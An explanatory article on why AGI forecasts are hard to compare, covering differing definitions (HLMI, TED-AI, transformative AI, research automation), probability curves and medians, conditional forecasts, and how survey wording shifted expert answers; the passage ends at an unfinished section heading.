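# Shared Definitions and Measures for Forecasting Artificial General Intelligence

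## What makes two AGI forecasts comparable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, though people disagree about the exact threshold. Researchers forecast its arrival by surveying experts, running public forecasting platforms and extrapolating measured trends. Governments, companies and research funders use these forecasts when they plan.

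The dates in AGI forecasts don't show on their own whether the forecasters disagree, because the forecasts may answer different questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same survey gave a later date, 2116, for when machines could take over every occupation. On Metaculus, a website where members post probabilities for future events, the median estimate in October 2025 for Barnett's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2033. These three dates span 83 years, but each answers a different question.

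### Probabilities, curves and median dates

A probabilistic forecast attaches a number to an event, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. When the open question is the date of an event, the forecaster needs a number for every date: the chance that the event will have happened by then. Plotted against time, these numbers form a cumulative curve. If T is the unknown date of the event, the height of the curve at year t is

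F(t) = P(T ≤ t).

The curve never falls, since anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The median date is the year in which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A forecaster with a median of 2047 thinks the event is as likely to happen before that year as it is to happen later or never. Some forecasters have no median date because their curves level off below 50 per cent.

The survey's curve puts the probability of machines doing every task at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, read two more points off it, 20 per cent by 2031 and 80 per cent by 2110. The probability therefore takes 16 years to rise from 20 to 50 per cent, then another 63 to reach 80. For the automation of every occupation, the probability doesn't reach 80 per cent until 2843. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points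 on the curve and never the median alone, because a single date doesn't show this spread.

### Where the forecasts come from

Expert surveys put the same questions to many researchers. The respondents know the technology well, but they have no track record on AGI, and few have any training in forecasting. A newer type of survey returns to the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes one such panel, which began in June 2025 and includes "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on geopolitical questions. The panel's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

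Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from anyone and combine them into a running estimate. Members can revise their forecasts as soon as a new model comes out. Each question has written conditions for how it will be judged. The platforms have a good record on clearly worded short-term questions, but that record may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.

Trend and compute models project a measured quantity forward to a level that the modeller equates with AGI or with a step towards it. Common choices are the computing power used to train a system ("compute") and the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Readers can inspect the projection, but the choice of level is much more a matter of judgement.

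### Four things that have to match

Two forecasts can differ and both be right if they define the event differently. For example, one neighbour might give a 90 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, meaning any drizzle anywhere in the county, while another gives 20 per cent, meaning enough rain to stop the afternoon's cricket.

AGI forecasts can differ because they refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it begins to have measurable effects on the economy or national security. In the review's example, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045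 can both be correct. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a longer list of what people mean by their "timelines", including the time until AI has taken over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead.

Two forecasts of the same event are directly comparable only if they report the same quantity. Suppose the neighbours agree to forecast rain on the cricket ground before six. One reports "70 per cent". Another reports "four o'clock", meaning the time by which rain has an even chance of having started. A third reports "three o'clock, if it rains at all". All three could describe the same belief, but one can't be subtracted from another.

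The apparent size of a disagreement depends on which quantity is compared. In the 2023 survey, the medians for the two questions are 2047 and 2116, which are 69 years apart, while the 10 per cent points are 2027 and 2037, which are ten years apart. The wording of the question would therefore seem to matter less to a planner worried about early arrival than to one who plans around the median.

"If it happens at all" matters too. In the spring of 2026 the same expert panel considered whether, before 2100, most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, under a fixed definition based on non-physical work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance and, supposing it happens, a median year of 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. To get the plain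 probability for each year, multiply by 0.8:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 per cent
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40 per cent
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent

The panel's unconditional median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, and linear interpolation puts it at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats the median answers to two questions as one person's beliefs. Still, comparing the panel's 2050, which assumes AGI happens, with the survey's unconditional 2047 makes the two forecasts look about seven years closer than they are.

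Ranges also need care, because they can measure different kinds of uncertainty. In late October 2025, a Metaculus page for a neighbouring question by Anthony (2020) showed a general AI forecast of June 2033, with the middle half of the forecast running from October 2028 to June 2045. That range describes uncertainty about the date, whereas a confidence interval around a survey average describes how precisely the sample estimates the average opinion. The interval in the 2023 survey was narrower than the one in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this came from the larger sample, not from any convergence of views.

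A conditional forecast applies only if its condition is met. For example, if a neighbour forecasts a dry afternoon provided the front passes to the north, the forecast doesn't cover what happens if the front comes south.

The survey respondents who gave the 2047 date were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but those who gave the 2116 date were not. Grace and colleagues mention this as one of several possible reasons for the gap and say they do not know the cause.

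In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives this forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" and also calls for such a slowdown. If governments or companies took that advice, the forecast would no longer apply, so a later arrival would not make it wrong.

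Two forecasters can agree about everything and still publish different probabilities if only one of them assumes that nobody slows development. Suppose both think the event has a 70 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, a 10 per cent chance if somebody does, and that there is a 40 per cent chance that somebody does. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. The forecaster who assumes no slowdown could publish "more likely than not", while the one who gives the overall probability could publish "less likely than not".

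A rain gauge under a tree measures less rain than one in an open field. If a club moves its gauge from the tree to the field in June, its records will show a wetter summer even if the rainfall hasn't changed.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project brought forward its forecast for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes part of the change to a new version of the time-horizon measurements published by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which showed a faster trend. The team also added results for newly released models, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. The shift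 of more than a year therefore combines new evidence about AI with changes to the measurements and to the time horizon required.

By August the group was unhappy relying on that gauge alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that no one knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other indicators, the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers and the revenue of AI companies. The November update is close to a controlled comparison, because the same authors forecast the same event on the same day from several kinds of evidence. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's latest estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, gave a median of February 2027. A simple projection of the systems' research judgement gave July or September 2027, and a projection from staff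 members' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The choice of indicator alone moved the date by more than a year.

The measurements differ from the other three items because two forecasts based on different evidence can still contradict each other, and the same outcome will eventually settle both. But a reader can't attribute the disagreement to judgement without first checking what evidence each forecaster had seen.

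Comparing forecasts also requires checking when each was made. The survey answers date from the autumn of 2023 and the Metaculus estimate from October 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress. Some of the fourteen-year gap between the survey's 2047 and Metaculus's 2033 may therefore be due to the survey's age.

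### Disagreement about words and disagreement about the world

The neighbours who differed over drizzle and cricket disagreed about what "rain" means, and that disagreement disappears once they adopt the same definition. If one then still puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 20 per cent and the other at 60, they disagree about the weather, and they will need to see what happens tomorrow rather than refine the definition further.

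Sarma and colleagues argue that different definitions and different stages account for much of the apparent disagreement between AGI forecasts, but that a substantial part remains when definitions and information are the same. They say that people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. The RAND team based this judgement on reading the literature and collected no data of its own.

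The team also discloses that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the text, which the human authors directed, checked and revised. They report correcting drafts that conflated distinct concepts, but at least two cases seem to remain. The summary describes the survey's 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment, although the instruction to respondents was "Think feasibility, not adoption". A later chapter discusses the 2023 survey's high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task, but defines it using an older survey's much lower bar. Neither error undermines the main finding, but both show how easy it is to confuse these definitions, even in a review written to keep them apart.

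The spread of answers to an identical question is better evidence that real disagreement remains. Adamczewski tabulated the raw answers of respondents who gave the probability that machines would be able to do every task within twenty years. The median answer was 30 per cent, but the middle 70 per cent of answers ran from 4 to 75 per cent. These people were asked about the same event, quantity and stated condition, and they answered in the same season, with the same news available. Some of the spread could still come from respondents interpreting "every task" differently.

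A question tied to a specific measurement leaves forecasters less room to interpret it differently. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI system would succeed 80 per cent of the time on METR's software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Members of the public may have known less about recent results. The two-year gap between experts and superforecasters is harder to attribute to different definitions.

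Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to three factual disputes: whether more computing power and data will be enough for current methods to reach AGI, how fast such systems would spread through the economy, and how quickly AI would improve once it could do AI research itself. Which of these matters depends on the event being forecast. Someone forecasting the first capable system inside a laboratory can ignore how long hospitals and law firms take to adopt it, but that may be the largest unknown for someone forecasting mass unemployment.

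## The different events that forecasters call AGI

Two people coined the term "artificial general intelligence" independently, and the early definitions already differed. Mark Gubrud used it first, in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes his definition, which describes systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can work almost anywhere "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed".

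In 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the same words to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel needed a book title and thought "Real AI" too provocative. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he said he felt that Legg's phrase lacked "pizazz" but had no better suggestion. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls hearing about Gubrud only some years later.

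The book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems nobody foresaw when the system was built. It doesn't mention human performance. Most of the events people now forecast are closer to Gubrud's definition, because they are defined by comparing machines with human workers.

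OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. The charter doesn't mention cost or exclude physical work.

These gaps have already caused an argument. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, reported that the policy writer Dean Ball had claimed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed because people could still do useful mental work that the model couldn't, such as running a vending machine at a profit. OpenAI's definition can't settle the disagreement because "most" allows for an unspecified number of failures.

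### Two thresholds called HLMI

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey from 2012 and 2013 that introduced the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). They defined it as a machine intelligence able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They wanted a definition based on behaviour, and a new term because respondents might have associated "AGI" or "singularity" with a particular group.

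They later thought that they should have explained "most", which could mean most entries on a list of professions or the professions in which most people work. One expert wrote back unable to say what a "typical human" was. The complaint is fair, because a typical human would perform surgery very badly, so the bar is very low unless the phrase means a typical surgeon.

The first survey by Grace and colleagues, in 2016, kept the term HLMI but changed its definition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Grace and colleagues used the same sentence in their 2023 survey, and told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes just from being human, such as being accepted on a jury.

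*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses a third version. In it, HLMI stands for "human-level machine intelligence", and the tasks come from O*NET, a database of occupations.

| | Müller and Bostrom | Grace and colleagues | *Forecasting AI Progress* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much work | Most professions | Every task | Over 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks |
| How well | At least as well as a typical human | Better than human workers | Better than the median person paid to do the task in 2019 |
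| How cheaply | Not stated | More cheaply than human workers | Not stated |

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues pair the 2023 survey's median of 2047 with the first column's definition, quoting Müller and Bostrom's wording as if it came from Grace and colleagues. The survey's respondents were actually estimating when AI would reach a much harder milestone.

The mistake affects how a reader should use the 2047 date. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do most professions passably. A consistent forecaster must therefore give the lower bar at least as high a probability at every date t:

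F(lower bar, t) ≥ F(higher bar, t)

So if the 2023 respondents were consistent, their 50 per cent date for Müller and Bostrom's threshold would be 2047 or earlier, though how much earlier is unknown.

Confusing the two definitions can also create a false trend. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2040. The later survey asked about a more demanding event, so anyone who thought both surveys had asked about the same one would conclude that experts had pushed it back seven years over a decade.

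### AI that beats the best experts

Some forecasters compare AI with the best people in each field. Greenblatt (2024) proposed "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*. TED-AI strictly beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, meaning tasks that a person could do remotely. It must also work at least twice as fast as the experts and cost no more than five times as much. The experts may use only AI that was available by January 2023, because otherwise they could defer to the new system and tie with it.

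A reader objected that some jobs depend on detailed experience of a particular operation, such as a stage in the supply chain for AI chips, so an AI might need a month of learning on the job before it could take over. Greenblatt agreed that the definition hadn't dealt with this, and now sets such experience aside.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also uses the name TED-AI, but with a different test. The system must be able to automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States if placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need only be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half the country's AI computing power. Automating a job arguably requires only work as good as the current employee's, so a system could pass this test without matching the top experts, even though the group's short definition requires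 it to match them. The group has mostly replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones like this one.

### Automation of AI research

Other forecasts concern the point at which AI can do AI research itself. A later post in Planned Obsolescence separates several milestones that go by this name. Let h be the share of a company's research progress that would disappear if it removed all the human researchers, and a the share that would disappear if it removed all the AI. Cotra's milestones are then:

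- adequacy, h < 1: AI alone makes at least some progress
- parity, a > h: losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people
- "full automation", h < 0.25: losing the people would slow progress by less than a quarter
- supremacy, h < 0: research would go faster without people

The two losses needn't add up to 100 per cent. Cotra expects that giving up all machinery would cut farm yields by well over 90 per cent, and that removing the people would cut them by 100 per cent. Farm machines are therefore extremely useful, but not adequate for farming without people.

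Cotra describes the 25 per cent condition, an admittedly arbitrary threshold, as somewhat beyond parity. It probably is in practice, but the definitions don't guarantee it. If either people or AI could do nearly all the work alone, a company might have h = 0.2 and a = 0.1, which meets the 25 per cent condition without reaching parity.

The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" is roughly a parity condition for coding alone, and the AI must meet it using no more than 5 per cent of the company's computing power. The group's "superhuman AI researcher" must also be as good at choosing and interpreting experiments as a staff in which everyone matches the company's best researcher.

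Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. For example, Cotra estimates that adequacy will come within the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The same person could therefore honestly answer "two years" or "five years", depending on the milestone.

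### Transformative AI

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term applies whether or not the AI resembles a human mind.

Because this leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

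- It can do everything human scientists would need to do, unaided, to develop a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, or both. It must do them unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

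Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other. The condition about jobs and wages describes what AI can do and what it costs, so a system could meet it before the economy changed at all.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for which Karnofsky was writing, later explained that readers often took the phrase to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk, which usually refers to a much smaller change than he meant.

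Forecasts of transformative AI still appear in lists of AGI forecasts. The AI Futures Project includes Cotra's 2020 estimate, with a median of 2050, in its history of AGI predictions, and notes in a footnote that the estimate was for transformative AI.

### Capability, deployment and social change

The RAND review's three stages (a capability exists, it is deployed, society changes) help sort these definitions. Sarma and colleagues note that the gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They also give three reasons AI might move through the stages faster: companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment.

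HLMI in all its versions, TED-AI and Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages condition belong to the first stage. So does OpenAI's definition on the most natural reading, although "outperform" could also describe systems already at work. Full automation of labour also belongs here, or may even come earlier, because Grace and colleagues count an occupation as automatable once machines "could be built" to do it better and more cheaply, even if nobody has built them.

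Cotra's definition of full research automation falls between RAND's first and second stages because it describes deployment inside one company, possibly without public access. The definition depends on what would happen if the leading AI company fired its technical staff, so the AI must already be doing research there or be able to take over quickly.

Cotra has also proposed a "self-sufficient AI population" as a target, which requires very wide deployment. If every human died, these AI systems and their robots, power plants and chip factories could keep making more copies of the AI indefinitely. A system with the necessary abilities wouldn't count if people still ran the power plants and it couldn't replace them in time. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage. Cotra expects companies to automate the production of AI as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who doubts that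 has a real disagreement about the future.

Only Karnofsky's first definition clearly belongs to the third stage, and even then the date is uncertain. Open Philanthropy explains that AI might make a transition inevitable well before most of the effects appear, just as the industrial revolution may already have made a transformed world inevitable by 1810. A forecaster therefore has to say whether the date refers to when the transition becomes inevitable or to when most of its effects appear.

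### Which definitions imply which

One definition implies another if every system that meets the first must also meet the second. The table uses this test strictly, with two allowances. It treats professions as bundles of tasks, an assumption that Grace and colleagues call debatable. It also counts a collection of machines as one system. Müller and Bostrom describe a single intelligence, but Grace and colleagues write of "machines", so thousands of specialised devices could together meet the definition used by Grace and colleagues even if none of them were general.

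| If this is met | These follow | These may still be unmet |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it | HLMI as Müller and Bostrom define it; OpenAI's AGI; full automation of labour; the ability to automate AI research; the jobs-and-wages condition | TED-AI, which also sets a minimum speed and names top experts; a transition in society |
| HLMI as Müller and Bostrom define it | None of the others | OpenAI's AGI, because matching people isn't outperforming them; the jobs-and-wages condition, because the system may cost too much |
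| OpenAI's AGI | None of the others | HLMI in either sense, because the most valuable work may be concentrated in a few professions |
| TED-AI | The ability to automate AI research, leaving cost aside | Any definition that includes enough physical work |
| Automation of AI research | None of the others | All definitions that require a wide range of work |
| Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages condition | None of the others | HLMI in either sense, because a few professions may account for most jobs; a transition in society |
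| A transition as large as the industrial revolution | None of the others | All the capability definitions, because narrow AI might cause it |

Grace and colleagues' HLMI implies most of the other events, so each of those is at least as probable as HLMI. Those events imply very little about whether HLMI has occurred.

Forecasters often predict that AI meeting one definition of AGI will also meet another, or soon will. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting Müller and Bostrom's definition would "likely" meet the jobs-and-wages condition. Cotra expects that AI which can automate its own research will soon learn physical work too. Both may well be right, but their predictions are empirical claims that someone who accepts the same definitions can reject.

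### Four hard cases

A system that can do all remote work but no physical work meets the task requirement for TED-AI and can automate AI research. It isn't HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, because their definition covers "every task", which includes wiring a house.

Müller and Bostrom's definition does not make clear whether a system must be able to do most kinds of job or the work of most people. A list of professions may contain dozens of kinds of analyst and only a few kinds of farm worker, even if far more people work on farms. A system could therefore do most of the listed professions without being able to do the work of most people.

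Karnofsky's condition can be met by share of either jobs or wages. If remote work made up 30 per cent of the world's jobs but earned 55 per cent of its wages, the system would meet the condition on wages, though not on jobs. It would also meet OpenAI's definition if it outperformed people and "economically valuable" refers to wages.

Suppose a system can do everything, including physical work, but its developer keeps it inside a laboratory. It could meet every capability definition, including that of Grace and colleagues, which doesn't depend on adoption, but there would be no transition in society and no self-sufficient AI population. Outsiders might not know that the system exists, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that even controlled tests could reliably establish such broad abilities. A forecast about capability could therefore come true years before anyone outside the company could confirm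 it.

Definitions of AGI that otherwise look similar can differ in how much a system may cost to run. A system might do the same work as a person who earns $50 an hour, but cost $150 an hour to run. Müller and Bostrom's definition has no cost condition, so the system can pass. Grace and colleagues require lower costs than a human's, so it fails. Greenblatt allows up to five times the human cost, so it passes that part of the TED-AI test. Karnofsky requires a cost in the "same range" as a human's, which probably excludes it. If the running cost halved every year, it would take about 1.6 years to fall below $50. During that time, two forecasters who differed only in their definitions could disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

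Greenblatt originally required AI to cost at most half as much as people, but dropped this after noticing that AI could fail the test because it did the work so well. Once AI can do the work better than people, employers will want more computing power and fewer people. Computing prices should then rise and wages should fall until employers have little reason to prefer one over the other. One remedy is to replace current prices in the test with the prices people would have expected from earlier trends without AI.

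The looser limit also has a drawback. Another reader pointed out that human mental work isn't obsolete if people can still do some tasks for a fifth of the price of using AI.

The last case is a system that can attempt almost anything but does much of it badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that such systems were already AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), explains that they treat generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow and the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

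Developers trained those models only to predict the next word in a text. Doing this well requires extensive knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and the models could also do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities.

Some people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, which complicates this argument because it suggests that human language and reasoning are at least partly separate. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't divide the two so cleanly, and that current models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

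Two of the researchers who promoted AGI long before the large companies did are unconvinced. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet or use so much computing power. In his view, it would be more compact than a person and would learn and reason better than one, despite having read less. Goertzel, who had been using OpenAI's model Astra in September 2026, found that it worked faster than he could but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and he thought it lacked creativity.

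Neither reply quite answers the claim about generality. Bach's standard is about how efficiently a system learns, but a system could learn inefficiently and still handle a very wide range of problems. His standard would also exclude people, since he wants something that learns better than they do. Goertzel objects mostly to the level of the work, although creativity could count as an ability that a general system should have. He also calls the human level "an arbitrary point", which fits a definition of AGI that doesn't mention human level.

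The 2023 models met none of the capability definitions in the table, all of which require at least human-level work of some kind. Someone who shares Agüera y Arcas's view that AGI has already arrived can therefore still forecast when HLMI or TED-AI will arrive, and could agree on those dates with someone who thinks AGI is decades away.

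## How question wording changes expert answers

Researchers can also give very different dates for what looks like the same event, depending on the wording of the question. The surveys by Grace and colleagues are the best evidence of this because the team randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question.

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports the 2023 round of a survey of AI researchers that was also run in 2016 and 2022, with almost identical questions each time. For the 2023 round, the survey team looked up everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a 15 per cent response rate. Respondents were paid $50 for about 16 minutes' work. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which gave people with strong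 views on AI risk little extra reason to reply.

The people who replied may still not be typical. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than others and were less likely to take part, so the published dates may be somewhat late. But this can't explain a difference between the answers to two wordings, because people were randomly assigned a wording after they had opened the survey.

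### Every task or every occupation

Some respondents were asked about HLMI, which covers every task. Others were asked about full automation of labour, which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation meets that standard when machines "could be built to carry out the task" better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The 2023 results include 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation.

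| Survey round | HLMI, 10 per cent chance | HLMI, 50 per cent chance | Full automation, 10 per cent chance | Full automation, 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

(The paper's main text puts the 2016 median for full automation at 2136 instead of 2138.)

In 2023, the median forecast for full automation was 69 years later than the median for HLMI, and the gap was even wider in the earlier rounds. This is puzzling because occupations are made of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a surgeon does, including examining patients, operating on them and writing up notes. The same goes for every other occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The question even uses "the task" to refer to an occupation.

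Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. But random assignment should have made the two groups' beliefs roughly the same, so something about the questions must have caused most of the gap.

The gap also appears in the raw answers, before curve fitting. Adamczewski found that when respondents gave a probability for twenty years ahead, the median was 30 per cent for HLMI and 2 per cent for full automation.

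Both questions were about feasibility, although some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. Sarma and colleagues instead assume that full automation required deployment, in which case slow adoption would explain a long delay.

### A fixed year or a fixed probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents estimated the number of years until the probability of HLMI reached 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent used the same format throughout the survey.

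Someone with a definite forecast could answer in either format from the same cumulative curve, F(t). The first format asks for the year at which F reaches a given height, and the second for the height of F in a given year. If the two groups had similar beliefs, their answers should have traced roughly the same curve, but the median answers in Adamczewski's tables don't:

| Fixed probability | Median answer | Fixed period | Median answer |
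|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5 years | 10 years | 10 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 20 years | 20 years | 30 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 50 years | 40 years | 50 per cent |

Respondents who were given a 50 per cent probability and asked how many years away HLMI was gave a median answer of 20 years. Those who were given 20 years and asked for the probability gave a median answer of only 30 per cent. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves, which put the 50 per cent date 17 years away (about 2040) in one format and 34 years away (about 2057) in the other. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

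The same thing happened with individual occupations. When respondents were asked how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50 per cent. When others were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent, about 85 per cent of them gave a year before 2043.

This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI median between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The shift still seems to be real, because both rounds used the same formats. When Grace and colleagues compared only answers to the fixed-probability version, the 50 per cent date had come forward by about 12 years.

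### Why the answers differ

One possible explanation is that "every task" brings to mind typical tasks, such as translating a page or writing some code, while "every occupation" brings to mind whole careers with years of accumulated judgement. In the paper's chart of expected dates, the automation of surgeons, the automation of AI researchers and the solving of a famous open problem in mathematics, which is a single task, all come after HLMI. None of these could come later than HLMI if the respondents had taken "every task" literally, so they probably didn't search for the hardest task before answering.

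The respondents who estimated a date for full automation had more help thinking of hard cases. They first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and finally gave a date for all occupations.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This could account for some of the gap, but a rough calculation suggests that it can't account for most of it. Let N mean that no such disruption happens. If full automation comes no later than HLMI, then for any date t

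P(full automation by t) ≥ P(N) × P(HLMI by t, given N).

The median answers for twenty years ahead give 0.02 ≥ P(N) × 0.30, so P(N), the probability of no major disruption to science, is at most about 7 per cent. Respondents would therefore have to think a major disruption was at least about 93 per cent likely. This calculation treats the medians of two groups as one person's beliefs, but even a much looser version would require the researchers to be very pessimistic.

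The survey can't show which difference caused the gap, because the unit of work, the assumption and the preceding questions all changed together. Grace and colleagues could separate these effects by, for example, asking some people about HLMI straight after the questions on surgeons and truck drivers.

Differences in how respondents pictured the event are a much weaker explanation for the format effect, since both halves of the HLMI group read the same definition. Some respondents may have misunderstood the format. The team discarded 555 answers from 206 people because the probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once. But these were about 3 per cent of the answers about dates, and careless mistakes should shift dates in both directions, whereas the fixed-year format produced later dates in all three rounds.

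I think a better explanation for the format effect is that people don't have a settled forecast to report. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. Most were probably working out an answer on the spot, starting from the numbers in the question. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on these dates "undefined or unstable" rather than say that the experts disagree.

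Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from another survey, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included example odds of unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because of their training in mathematics.

Still, authors from the two conferences in the earlier rounds and authors from the newly added venues gave HLMI dates within about three months of each other, on average. Large groups therefore respond consistently to a given wording, even if that wording partly creates the opinion.

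Another survey question slightly supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. Extending that pace in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But Grace and colleagues warn that progress in separate research areas has no clear relationship to machines doing every task.

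### Newer surveys

The 2023 medians are now three years old. Katja Grace's *FAQ* for AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, mentions a further round in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* treats much of the data from an earlier follow-up in 2019 as not directly comparable, because the organisers had reworded many of the questions.

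More recent surveys have used other wordings. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030, from the group's 2025 forecasting survey, for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. This definition leaves out physical work, and the respondents were taking part in a forecasting exercise, so the 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047 doesn't measure how far AI researchers have changed their minds.

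Wording also complicates comparisons of opinion on policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 survey, 35 per cent chose slower progress when asked which pace "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Researchers may have become more worried, but the different wording could explain some of the change.

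### Asking the same people again

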